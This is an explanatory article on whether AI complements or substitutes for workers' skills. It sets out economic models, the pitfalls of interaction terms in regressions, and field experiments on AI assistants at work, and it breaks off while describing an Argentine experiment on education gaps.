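# Does AI complement or substitute for workers' skills? Testing for interaction effects in labour-market data

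## What does it mean for AI to complement or substitute for a skill?

Economists call artificial intelligence (AI) a complement to a worker's skill if it makes the skill more valuable, and a substitute if it makes the skill less scarce. Theory allows either, and the same tool can complement one skill and substitute for another. The answer for a given skill can also depend on whether we look at what people produce or what they earn.

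Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support agents working for a large software company. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. With the assistant, less skilled agents resolved about 30 per cent more issues an hour. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled and experienced agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little. Novices and experts used the same software and kept answering customers, but expertise now gave agents a smaller advantage.

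### Replacing a worker, replacing an advantage

"Substitute" can mean two things. AI may do a job so that nobody needs to employ a person for it, or it may supply a skill that used to set one worker apart from another, while both keep working. Here, "substitute for a skill" has the second meaning, and the support agents are an example.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the same distinction with Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023. Both technologies save labour, but studios pay screenwriters for their storytelling skill, and only AI threatened to make that skill cheap.

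They also imagine a tool that guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through aircraft maintenance. Airlines would still need workers, and might even hire more, but certified mechanics' pay would fall because the work would no longer require their training. A second imaginary tool suggests tests, fills in the paperwork and helps trained mechanics with rare faults. This tool would extend their expertise, though senior mechanics might face more competition from juniors who could now do harder repairs.

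### The definition, with numbers

We can model a worker's output with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs, which here are skill and AI. The marginal product of skill is the extra output from a little more skill. AI complements the skill if more AI raises that marginal product, and substitutes for the skill if more AI lowers it.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a novice resolves 2 chats an hour and an expert 3. With an AI assistant, the novice resolves 2.6 and the expert 3.1. Both have gained, but the expert's advantage has shrunk from one chat an hour to half a chat, so AI has substituted for expertise. If the assistant had instead raised the novice to 2.2 and the expert to 3.8, the advantage would have grown to 1.6 chats, and AI would have complemented expertise. Economists usually test for this by adding the product of AI and skill to a regression and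 looking at the sign of its coefficient.

The same definition works for pay. A wage premium is the proportion by which one group's pay exceeds another's. The college wage premium, for example, compares college graduates with people who stopped at high school. Researchers often state such gaps in log points, where one log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of pay. Five log points is a gap of about 5 per cent, but the two measures diverge as gaps grow, and 40 log points is about 49 per cent.

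For a whole economy the standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function. In the version that Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, call the canonical model, output Y comes from high-skill workers H and low-skill workers L:

Y = [(aH)^ρ + (bL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The terms a and b stand for how productive each group is with the available technology. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how readily employers swap one group for the other when relative wages change. If σ is 1.6 and graduates' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to everyone else's, employers cut their relative use of graduates by about 1.6 per cent. At σ = 0, employers use the two groups in fixed proportions whatever their relative wages. As σ grows without limit, the groups become interchangeable.

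If employers pay each group its marginal product, the wage premium follows:

ln(premium) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × ln(a/b) − (1/σ) × ln(H/L)

With σ at 1.6, a technology that makes graduates 10 per cent more productive relative to others raises the premium by a little under 4 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in the relative number of graduates lowers it by about 6 per cent. The technology raises the premium only if σ is above 1. Below 1, employers cannot easily use one group in place of the other, so making graduates more productive creates more graduate work than employers want at the existing premium, and the premium falls. Acemoglu and Autor report that most estimates lie between 1.4 and 2, which is why economists came to expect that technology aimed at graduates would raise their relative pay.

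In the canonical model, technology only makes workers more productive, so the model can't represent AI taking over part of someone's job. It also implies that any technological progress raises everyone's wages, but the real earnings of less-educated American men fell for decades.

### Two kinds of knowledge

One remedy is to give AI its own place in the formula. That requires a view of what AI supplies, and many economists start by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge can be written down and taught, like the rules of a tax code. Tacit knowledge is judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) gives the examples of an experienced nurse's intuition and a caseworker's feel for the field. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Ide's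 *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that people usually need tacit knowledge to use codified knowledge, because they have to interpret written instructions and fit them to a messy situation.

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect* (a different work from the bank's), build this into a constant-elasticity function. They treat schooling as a rough proxy for codified knowledge and years of work as a rough proxy for tacit knowledge. A worker's own codified knowledge E and the machine's M add up to a single pool, which then combines with tacit knowledge T:

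Y = [αZ^ρ + (1 − α)T^ρ]^(1/ρ), where Z = E + M

Suppose one worker has 10 units of codified knowledge and a better-educated colleague has 12, or 20 per cent more. If AI adds 10 units to each, they have 20 and 22, and the colleague's lead shrinks to 10 per cent. Both may earn more than before, but the return to schooling, meaning the proportional rise in pay from one more year of education, has fallen. In this model, it falls whatever the value of σ.

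The return to experience, by contrast, rises with abundant codified knowledge if σ between the pool and tacit knowledge is below 1, because judgement becomes relatively scarce. The same tool can therefore substitute for schooling and complement experience. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors assume that σ is below 1 here rather than estimating it. They also allow for AI to make experience with old routines obsolete, which pushes the return to experience down late in a career.

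More basically, Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, think that AI supplies more than codified knowledge. Older software needed a programmer to spell out each step, so it could not do tasks that people did by feel. In their view, systems that learn from examples have arguably overcome that limit. The support assistant fits their account, since Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that it captured habits of the best agents and passed them on to the rest. If AI can also pick up tacit knowledge, the arithmetic that shrinks the return to schooling applies to experience as well.

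### Which tasks AI takes over

The other remedy is to analyse the tasks within a job. A task is a single piece of work, such as reconciling a bank statement, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the usual set-up. Within one task, workers and machines are close substitutes, and the firm picks the cheaper. Across tasks they are complements, because a finished car needs brakes as well as a welded chassis. AI that replaces a person at one task can therefore raise the value of their other work.

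Whether AI complements or substitutes for a skill depends on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that computers transformed after 1980. Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do this work, and wages rose 39 per cent while employment fell 32 per cent. Scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing for which inventory clerks had needed training, leaving them with counting and shelving. Their wages fell 13 per cent and employment rose 175 per cent.

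In their 2025 journal article *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Their explanation assumes that each worker must be able to do every task left in the bundle. They concede that the case of the accounting clerks could also be explained by productivity rising until customers wanted no more of the work.

The clerks also illustrate a limit of AI exposure scores, which appear throughout this literature. AI exposure is how far AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it. AI use is whether, or how much, a particular worker uses AI at work. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors stress that exposure scores capture what is technically feasible and leave out the costs, laws and social factors that govern adoption. The scores also don't show whether AI would complement or substitute for workers' skills. A score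 for exposure to computers would have put both kinds of clerk near the top.

### Output, pay and employment

AI can affect a worker's output, earnings and chances of being hired, and it may make a skill more valuable for one of these outcomes but less valuable for another. For employment, the question is whether AI widens or narrows the gap in job prospects between more and less skilled people.

Higher output does not necessarily raise workers' pay. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of cable installers who get a faster tool. If the price of an installation falls by more than output per worker rises, the installers earn less while producing more. The effect on hiring is even less certain. A firm whose novices perform better with AI might hire more novices, or it might invest in a stronger system that replaces them. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors mention both possibilities and say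 that their data include neither wages nor the mix of people the firm hired, so their result concerns only output.

Output with AI is also a poor guide to what a person knows. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave adults in Argentina a business problem to solve. An AI assistant closed most of the productivity gap between less and more educated participants, but a gap remained once the assistant was removed.

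### What computers led economists to expect

The support-centre result surprised people because the previous technology, computers, had favoured more educated workers. The American college wage premium rose from 1980 to about 2015. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, attributes the rise to computers increasing the demand for graduates while the supply of graduates grew more slowly than it had in mid-century. Economists call a technology skill-biased when it raises demand for more educated workers relative to others. Studies inside firms also found that employers who adopted information technology tended to use more skilled labour.

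Skill bias explains only part of computers' effect on jobs and pay. Computers were good at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and many of those tasks were in middle-paid jobs such as bookkeeping, data entry and assembly-line work. Those jobs declined while employment grew in well-paid professions and low-paid services. This is routine-biased technical change, and it could hurt a clerk with a diploma more than a cleaner without one. Rising returns to education also explain a shrinking share of the growth in American wage inequality, which Katz puts at 75 per cent between 1980 and 2000 and 33 per cent between 2000 and 2023. The college premium has been flat since 2015.

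Under either account, a technology that helped the weakest performers in an office job most was unexpected. It seems less surprising in light of earlier history, when factories eliminated the skilled trade of handloom weaving and gave simpler work to others.

### Two expectations for AI

Some expect AI to be skill-levelling, helping weaker workers more than stronger ones. They reason that AI supplies things weaker workers lack and stronger workers already have, such as fluent prose or the right diagnosis. Newer workplace evidence includes *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which the lowest-rated support agents gained the most in customer ratings.

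Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, apply this idea to pay. In their model, AI substitutes for graduates much as robots substitute for less educated workers, and AI narrows the graduate pay premium if it is a closer substitute for graduates than non-graduates are. In their simulation, graduates earn twice as much as other workers when there is no AI, and about one and a half times as much when the stock of AI is worth double the stock of robots. The size of this fall results from their choice of the key elasticity, which they did not estimate.

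The opposite expectation is that AI, like the computer, will be skill-biased. Using AI well requires asking the right question, noticing when the answer is wrong and deciding what to keep, and stronger workers tend to be better at this. Even in the Argentine experiment, where AI had a large levelling effect, the more educated participants wrote more structured and disciplined prompts. Cruces and his co-authors also list studies in which stronger participants gained more, including one of software developers and one of Kenyan entrepreneurs. Acemoglu and his co-authors class "expertise-leveling" tools as ambiguous for workers, since newcomers gain from them partly at the expense of people who spent years acquiring the expertise.

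AI could complement some workers' skills and substitute for others' within the same occupation. Autor and Thompson give the example of programming. AI removes the dull parts of a senior engineer's job and leaves architecture and design, so Autor and Thompson expect senior productivity and pay to rise. For junior programmers, writing working code was the expert part of the job, and AI now does it quickly and cheaply. Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall, though employment may grow as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical training enter the field.

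## How does an interaction term test for this, and where can it mislead?

To test whether AI complements a skill, economists usually estimate a regression like this one across many workers:

ln(pay) = b0 + b1·AI + b2·skill + b3·(AI × skill) + controls + error

AI equals 1 for a worker who has it and 0 for one who doesn't. Skill might be years of schooling, and output can replace pay as the outcome. The product AI × skill is the interaction term. Skill is the moderator, meaning that the size or sign of AI's effect depends on it.

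Among workers without AI, one more year of schooling goes with b2 more log pay. Among workers with AI, it goes with b2 + b3. So b3 is the difference between the two returns to schooling. It is positive if AI complements schooling and negative if AI substitutes for schooling. It also shows how the effect of AI varies with schooling, since AI changes the log pay of a worker with s years of schooling by b1 + b3·s.

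b1 is the effect of AI on a worker whose skill is zero. Suppose skill is measured in years of schooling, b1 is 0.30 and b3 is −0.02 (invented figures). The 0.30 is the effect for someone who never went to school, though it can be misread as a large gain for workers in general. The effect is 0.06 after 12 years of schooling and −0.02 after 16. Researchers can avoid this confusion by centring, which means subtracting a typical value from everyone's skill. If they subtract 14 years, b1 becomes 0.02, the effect for someone with 14 years of schooling, and b3 stays the same.

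Some published work gets this wrong. A comment under Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a study of patient safety in which the coefficient on hospital leadership was about 1 and its interaction with large hospitals was about −1. The researchers concluded that leadership mattered, and mattered more in small hospitals, but their estimates implied that it made no difference in large ones.

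### Comparing before and after

Data from a single point in time can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between people who have it and people who don't. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. If pay rose by 10 log points in exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 12 in the others, the estimate is −2 log points. In a regression, this is the coefficient on exposed × after. To test whether the value of a skill changed, researchers multiply this term by skill, which gives a triple interaction.

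Levy Yeyati and colleagues apply this to American survey records of hourly pay from 2018 to June 2026. They compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed. With E for exposed, P for after the release and S for schooling, the part of their equation that concerns schooling is:

ln(pay) = … + b·S + g·(E × S) + p·(P × S) + d0·(E × P) + d·(E × P × S) + …

The coefficient g accounts for schooling already paying more in exposed occupations before the release, p for any change in the return to schooling common to all occupations, and d0 for a general rise or fall in exposed occupations' pay. The remaining coefficient, d, measures how much the return to schooling changed in exposed occupations relative to the others. Before the release, an extra year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay in exposed occupations and 1.7 in the others. Afterwards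 the figures were 6.9 and 1.7, and d, calculated before rounding, is −0.55. If the researchers had left out g, d would have included some of the gap that existed before the release.

The estimate measures an effect of AI only if the return to schooling would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI. This is the parallel trends assumption applied to the return to a skill, so average pay can still follow different trends in the two groups.

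Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, but researchers can check whether the returns moved together beforehand. An event study replaces the single "after" variable with a variable for each year and compares every year with the last year before the release. If the returns moved together, the coefficients for earlier years should be close to zero. For schooling, Levy Yeyati and his co-authors find earlier coefficients between −0.12 and 0.10 log points, and they find no sign of a prior trend in a joint test (p = 0.90).

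They also compared the two least exposed quarters with each other, where AI should have mattered little. The return to schooling appeared to fall by about as much as in their main result, but the event study showed that the gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT existed. With only the before-and-after estimate, a researcher would have wrongly attributed this earlier trend to AI.

Passing the check offers little reassurance when the estimates are imprecise. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares neighbourhoods using five million job advertisements. It estimates that one standard deviation more exposure lowered advertised pay by about 15 log points after the release. The coefficient for 2020 is 6.5 log points, which the paper treats as no different from zero (p = 0.46). That p-value implies a 95 per cent interval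 from roughly −11 to 24, so the test could not rule out an earlier decline as large as the estimated effect.

### The scale can reverse the sign

The sign of b3 can also depend on how the outcome is measured. Suppose a novice makes 10 units an hour and an expert makes 20, and AI adds 4 units to the novice's output and 5 to the expert's.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in units | Gain in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
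| Novice | 10 | 14 | 4 | 0.336 |
| Expert | 20 | 25 | 5 | 0.223 |
| Expert minus novice | 10 | 11 | +1 | −0.113 |

With output measured in units, b3 is +1 and AI complements expertise, but with output in logs, b3 is −0.113 and AI substitutes for it. Both calculations are correct, because the expert's lead over the novice grew from 10 units to 11 while the ratio of their output fell from 2 to about 1.8. If the novice gains 4 units, the two coefficients have opposite signs whenever the expert gains between 4 and 8. Both are positive above 8 and negative below 4.

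The same problem arises in epidemiology. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) analyses deaths among people exposed to smoking, asbestos, both or neither. Smoking and asbestos together caused about 438 more deaths per 100,000 people than the sum of their separate effects, but the same data contain no detectable interaction on a log scale.

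The right scale depends on the question. A marginal product is measured in units of output, but a wage premium is a proportion, so most studies of pay use logs. A study of output in units can therefore find complementarity where a study of pay finds substitution, even if employers pay every worker by the unit. Publishing the four averages (each group, with and without AI) lets readers work out the interaction on both scales.

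Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an employer calls an applicant back, raise a similar problem. Researchers often analyse them with logit or probit models, which convert a score into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steep in the middle and flattens near 0 and 1, so the same increase in score raises the probability by different amounts depending on where a person starts.

Suppose AI adds 1 to every applicant's log-odds of a callback, so the coefficient on AI × skill in a logit model is zero. A weak applicant goes from −3 to −2, and the chance of a callback rises from 5 to 12 per cent. A strong applicant goes from 0 to 1, and the chance rises from 50 to 73 per cent. The gap widens by 16 percentage points. In an easier market, where the weak applicant starts at 0 and the strong one at 2, the coefficient is still zero, but the weak applicant gains 23 points and the strong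 one only 7, so the gap narrows by 16 points.

Ai and Norton's *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (2003) pointed out that the true interaction can even have the opposite sign from the coefficient. They searched 13 economics journals from 1980 to 2000 and found 72 articles with interaction terms in such models. None of the 72 interpreted the coefficient correctly, according to Norton, Wang and Ai in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*. They recommend calculating the four predicted probabilities and taking the difference between the two gains, as in the example above. Because the answer varies with the starting point, Greene's *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models* (2010) recommends examining the effects without relying on statistical tests.

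Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, thinks the coefficient is sometimes the right thing to report. If we want to know whose chances of a job improve most, the logit curve is part of the answer. But when callbacks are only a proxy for something else, such as the quality of an application, the curve distorts the comparison, and the coefficient is closer to what we want to measure. He adds that switching to linear regression, as many economists do, hides the problem without solving it.

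### Straight lines and thin data

Under the formula b1 + b3·s, the effect of AI changes by the same amount with every extra unit of skill. But AI might help workers with mid-level skills most, if beginners can't judge its answers and experts don't need them. A straight line fitted to that pattern could be flat, and the researcher would report no interaction.

Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2018), in *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models*, re-examined 46 interactions from 22 articles in leading political science journals. The effect changed linearly with the moderator in only about 48 per cent of cases. When they dropped the assumption of linearity, in roughly 70 per cent of cases they could not reject that the effect was the same at typical low and high values of the moderator. Their sample contains no labour economics, but economists use the same regression.

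They also found researchers reporting effects at values of the moderator where there was hardly any data. To estimate what AI does for people with 18 years of schooling, a study needs people with about that much schooling both with and without AI. Otherwise the estimate comes from extending a line fitted to people with different amounts of schooling.

The American pay data have this weakness. In the least exposed occupations, workers average between 10 and 14 years of schooling, and in the most exposed between 13 and 19. The researchers describe the overlap as almost non-existent. Suppose university degrees had lost value everywhere after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, while finishing high school kept its value. The return to schooling would have fallen mainly in exposed occupations, because most graduates work there, and d would have been negative. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors let each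 occupation have its own return to schooling before the release, and the estimate hardly changes. This accounts for permanent differences between occupations, but not for a general fall in the value of degrees.

Hainmueller and his co-authors recommend either splitting the moderator into low, middle and high thirds and estimating the effect separately in each, or fitting a smooth curve. With both methods, they recommend showing how many people with and without the treatment lie at each value of the moderator. If the effect actually changes linearly with the moderator, these methods give somewhat less precise estimates than a linear interaction term. They can also find a nonlinear interaction that does not exist if the researcher models every other relationship as linear, as Beiser-McGrath and Beiser-McGrath show in *Consequences of model misspecification for the estimation of nonlinear interaction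 effects*.

The American study first modelled experience with a quadratic, which forces the change in the return to experience to follow a straight line over the career. That line crossed zero at 18.1 years. More flexible curves had the same broad shape but left the crossing point uncertain, so the researchers treat 18.1 years as a useful summary rather than a real threshold.

### Too few workers

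Estimating an interaction takes far more data than estimating an average effect. Gelman considers an experiment with N people, split evenly between two types, in which half of each type get the treatment. The estimated average effect is the difference between the mean outcomes of two groups of N/2, and its standard error is 2σ/√N, where σ is the spread of outcomes within a group. The estimated interaction is the difference between two such differences, each between groups of N/4, and its standard error is 4σ/√N.

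The estimate of the interaction is therefore twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, the study needs 16 times as many people to estimate it with the same relative precision. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting that interaction. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only exaggerated estimates are statistically significant.

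The figure of 16 depends on the interaction being half the size of the average effect. If the treatment adds 10 for one type of person and 30 for the other, the experiment needs only 4 times the sample. If it adds nothing for one and 40 for the other, the original sample is enough. So an experiment of ordinary size can detect AI helping novices and doing nothing for experts, but it will usually miss a moderate difference. A small trial that finds no significant interaction is therefore poor evidence that AI helps everyone equally.

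Some researchers conclude that novices gain more from AI than experts because its effect is statistically significant only among novices, without testing the interaction. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this among the reasons why so many small studies seem to find interactions. Suppose novices gain 5 units and experts 3, each with a standard error of 2. Only the novices' gain is significant, but the difference between the groups is 2 with a standard error of 2.8, which could easily be chance.

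The result from He and her co-authors' Beijing data changes greatly under a stricter test. Across all neighbourhoods and years from 2018 to 2024, the coefficient on exposure × education is −1.286 and highly significant, which they interpret as AI eroding the value of education. Five of those seven years came before or during the year of ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can hardly explain most of this estimate. When they fix exposure at its 2018 level and compare neighbourhoods before and after the release, the triple interaction is −0.135 (p = 0.18), which they call preliminary support. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.06, which is consistent with a large levelling effect or none.

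### Skill measured by past output

Studies of output often group workers by their performance before AI arrived, but that performance partly reflects temporary luck. Suppose two agents each resolve 10 chats a day in the long run, but in the month when the researcher measures skill, one averages 12 and the other 8. The next month both return to 10, so the "weak" agent has improved by 2 and the "strong" one has fallen by 2 without either using AI. This regression to the mean looks exactly like skill-levelling.

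A control group solves most of the problem of regression to the mean. Agents without AI also drift back towards their averages, so the researcher can subtract their drift if the regression includes an after × past output term. It also helps to measure skill over a long period or with a separate test. Even then, if luck affects who counts as skilled, the two groups will be more alike than true experts and novices, and the study will tend to understate a real interaction.

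Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes cover letters. The researchers scored each letter from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording matched the job post, and used each worker's average score before the launch as a measure of writing ability. Access to the tool raised the score by 0.0209 on average. The gain was 0.0112 smaller for each additional standard deviation of earlier writing ability, so the tool substituted for writing skill.

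The equation Cui and his co-authors print for this test has no after × ability term, so the 0.0112 includes the effect of anything that narrowed differences in letter quality across the whole site. Luck probably accounts for only a small part of it, because members with access had been sending about 19 bids in each active week, enough for a fairly stable average. GPT-4 is harder to rule out, because OpenAI released it a month before the site's tool and anyone could pay for it. Cui and his co-authors allow for its average effect on members with access, but not for the possibility that it helped weaker writers more.

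### One skill standing in for another

Even when an experiment assigns AI at random, it doesn't assign experience at random. Experienced workers may also be older, be better educated and handle different customers, so if they gain less from AI, any of these differences could be the reason. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, therefore distinguish showing that an effect differs between groups, which an interaction term can do, from showing that the trait defining the groups causes the difference, which it usually cannot. To show the cause, an experimenter would have to vary skill too, for instance by training a random half of the workers and then giving AI to a random half of the trained workers and a random half of the untrained.

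Without such an experiment, researchers can interact AI with several traits at once and see which coefficient remains significant, though each added interaction reduces statistical power. Some traits, such as experience and schooling, overlap partly because of how they are measured. Surveys rarely record how long people have worked, so economists estimate experience as age minus years of schooling minus six. A 30-year-old with 12 years of schooling therefore has 12 years of estimated experience, while one with 16 years of schooling has 8. Among people of the same age, a study that tested experience alone would partly be testing schooling with the sign reversed. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors test both together.

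### Who chooses to use AI

Outside experiments, workers mostly choose whether to use AI, and those who do may be more ambitious or have more work to hand over. On Freelancer.com, 65 per cent of workers with access tried the tool, and those who did had been bidding much more often beforehand. Comparing users with non-users would therefore mix the tool's effect with differences that existed before anyone used it.

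Cui and colleagues instead compare workers with and without access to the tool, whether or not they used it. This understates the effect of using the tool, because many people with access ignored it, so they also use access as an instrument for use. This amounts to dividing the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused, and it raises the estimated effect on the letter score from 0.0209 to 0.1765. The method assumes that access changed letters only through use of the tool, and the estimate applies to letters that workers wrote with the tool because they had access.

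Workers also chose whether to have access, since it depended on the membership plan they picked. Those with access had been active for about seven weeks before the launch, compared with two for the rest, and had better reputations. The comparison therefore still depends on the assumption of parallel trends.

A negative interaction between access and skill could mean that stronger workers gain less from using the tool or that fewer of them use it. The second explanation looks unlikely here, because users and non-users had written similarly tailored letters before the launch.

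### Three ways to study the labour market

Studies of pay and employment apply these methods to three kinds of data. Some use occupation averages, with one figure for each occupation and period, to test whether pay or employment changed differently in exposed occupations that require more of some skill. The Beijing study does the same with neighbourhoods instead of occupations. These averages are easy to obtain and cover whole economies, but they also change when the makeup of the workforce changes. If firms stop hiring juniors, average pay in the occupation rises even if nobody gets a raise.

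Other studies match individual records to an exposure score for each person's occupation, as in the American pay data. This lets researchers compare people with different schooling or experience within the same occupation. But every lawyer gets the same score, including those who never use a chatbot. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors have 655,919 pay records, but exposure varies across only 253 occupations, and they calculate their standard errors accordingly. The results can still mislead if the mix of people who stay in an occupation changes. If only the strongest young workers keep their jobs, young workers' pay will seem to hold up.

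The third design uses individual records that include each worker's own AI use, as in the Freelancer.com study. These records identify who used the tool, but the main worry becomes selection, since workers who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect the two groups share. For example, after the cover-letter tool arrived, employers gave less weight to tailored letters, including those that workers had written without it.

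## Who gains more from AI on the same task, weaker or stronger workers?

The most direct way to test whether AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers is to assign people the same work, give only some of them an AI tool, and compare how much each group gains. In most studies of this kind, weaker workers gained more, though a few found the opposite. Nearly all of these studies compare people within one occupation, who differ much less in skill than workers in general.

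### Customer support

The American support agents got their GPT-3 assistant mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The company had a limited budget and two trainers ran all the onboarding sessions, so agents in the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output with the change among agents who did not yet have the tool. Access increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15 per cent, from 1.97. Managers decided who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but an earlier pilot in which the company picked about 25 agents at random gave similar results.

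The researchers measured skill by ranking agents against others at the same employer on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, and averaging the ranks over three months. The bottom fifth gained 0.5 resolutions an hour, or 36 per cent, and the top fifth showed no significant change. The best agents' advantage therefore shrank both in resolutions per hour and in logs. Among agents of similar skill, those in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing.

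Regression to the mean could explain part of why weaker agents gained more. On its own, though, it would have lowered output in the top third, and output rose in both the top and bottom thirds after agents got the assistant. The best agents probably had little to learn from the assistant, because its developers had given extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained it.

In January 2024 Alibaba picked 2,895 of 5,940 support agents at random and gave them an assistant built on its Qwen language models. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Over four weeks, access cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9 per cent and raised the average customer rating by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem as often as before.

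*Generative AI in Action* sorts the agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. Ratings rose by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth, 0.19 in the next and 0.08 in the middle. They did not change significantly in the fourth group and fell by 0.28 in the top fifth. Agents in the middle improved most on the time taken to identify a problem, by 10.9 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent at the bottom and 3.9 per cent at the top.

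The ratings figures may well overstate the levelling. Customers rated only about 15 per cent of chats, so regression to the mean is a bigger worry here. Among bottom-fifth agents who had the assistant, the average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98. That rise is almost exactly the estimated effect, which implies that bottom-fifth agents without the assistant barely drifted back towards the average.

The decline at the top is better supported because it also appears in measures the researchers did not use to sort the agents. When top-fifth agents used the assistant, they spent longer away in other customers' chats and replied more slowly, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. All the agents had less than a year in the job, so the top fifth were the best of the newcomers.

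### Writing, consulting, software and taxis

Cruces and colleagues collect the main figures from three other experiments. In one, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave professional writing tasks to 444 college-educated workers and let some of them use the newly released ChatGPT. Those with access finished 0.83 standard deviations faster, and their writing was 0.45 standard deviations better. The people who had done worst without AI gained most.

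In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (released in 2023, published in 2026), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants with access completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster. Those who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved their scores by about 43 per cent, and those in the upper half by about 17 per cent. The gap in points must also have narrowed, unless the lower half started with less than about 40 per cent of the upper half's score, which seems unlikely within one elite firm. On a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, however, consultants who used it were about a fifth less likely to reach a correct solution, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026).

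Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments with 4,867 software developers at large firms. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by 26 per cent, and less experienced developers gained more. But Daniotti and colleagues (2026), using data on more than 160,000 developers, found gains concentrated among the experienced and little sign of any for beginners. The experiments are better evidence about the effect of access, because developers in the larger data set chose whether to use AI and what to build with it. The larger data set does cover a wider range of projects.

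AI tools other than chatbots can also narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Kanazawa and colleagues studied taxi drivers in Japan using an older, non-generative kind of AI that suggested routes where passengers were likely to be waiting. According to Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, it cut the time drivers spent looking for passengers by 5 per cent, and the least experienced drivers benefited most. The tool supplied a specific skill, knowing where to find passengers, that drivers otherwise learn over years.

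These early studies measured the effects of AI models that have since been far surpassed. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the writing and consulting experiments used ChatGPT and GPT-4, from 2022 and 2023. Stronger models may help different people, rather than just increase the same effect. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that the gap between workers can shrink and then grow as the technology improves.

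### When stronger people gained more

Three randomised experiments had the opposite result. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant for business advice. On average it had no significant effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, but those whose businesses had been doing badly did worse than they would have without it. However, each owner ran a different business and had to decide which advice to follow, so this is not a close comparison of people doing the same task.

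The second experiment took place at a university debating competition. In *When generative AI increases inequality*, Roldán randomly assigned some students to use ChatGPT while they prepared for one-on-one debates. High-skilled debaters gained significantly more than lower-skilled ones. He suggests that ability matters more when people face an unpredictable opponent and cannot copy and paste their answers.

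The third experiment, by Kim and colleagues, was on investment analysis, and Benzell and Myers list it among those in which AI widened the gap between workers.

These results show that AI does not always help weaker workers most, but they are too few and too varied to show how often stronger workers gain more.

### Comparing people with different levels of education

Even the weakest consultants at a consulting firm have degrees and have passed demanding interviews, so a narrower gap among them is weak evidence of a narrower gap between graduates and everyone else. To study the gap between education levels, Cruces and his co-authors recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina between September and November 2025. The less educated group (520 people) had finished high school but completed less than half of a further qualification. The more educated group (654) had completed more than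 half of one, and most had finished it.

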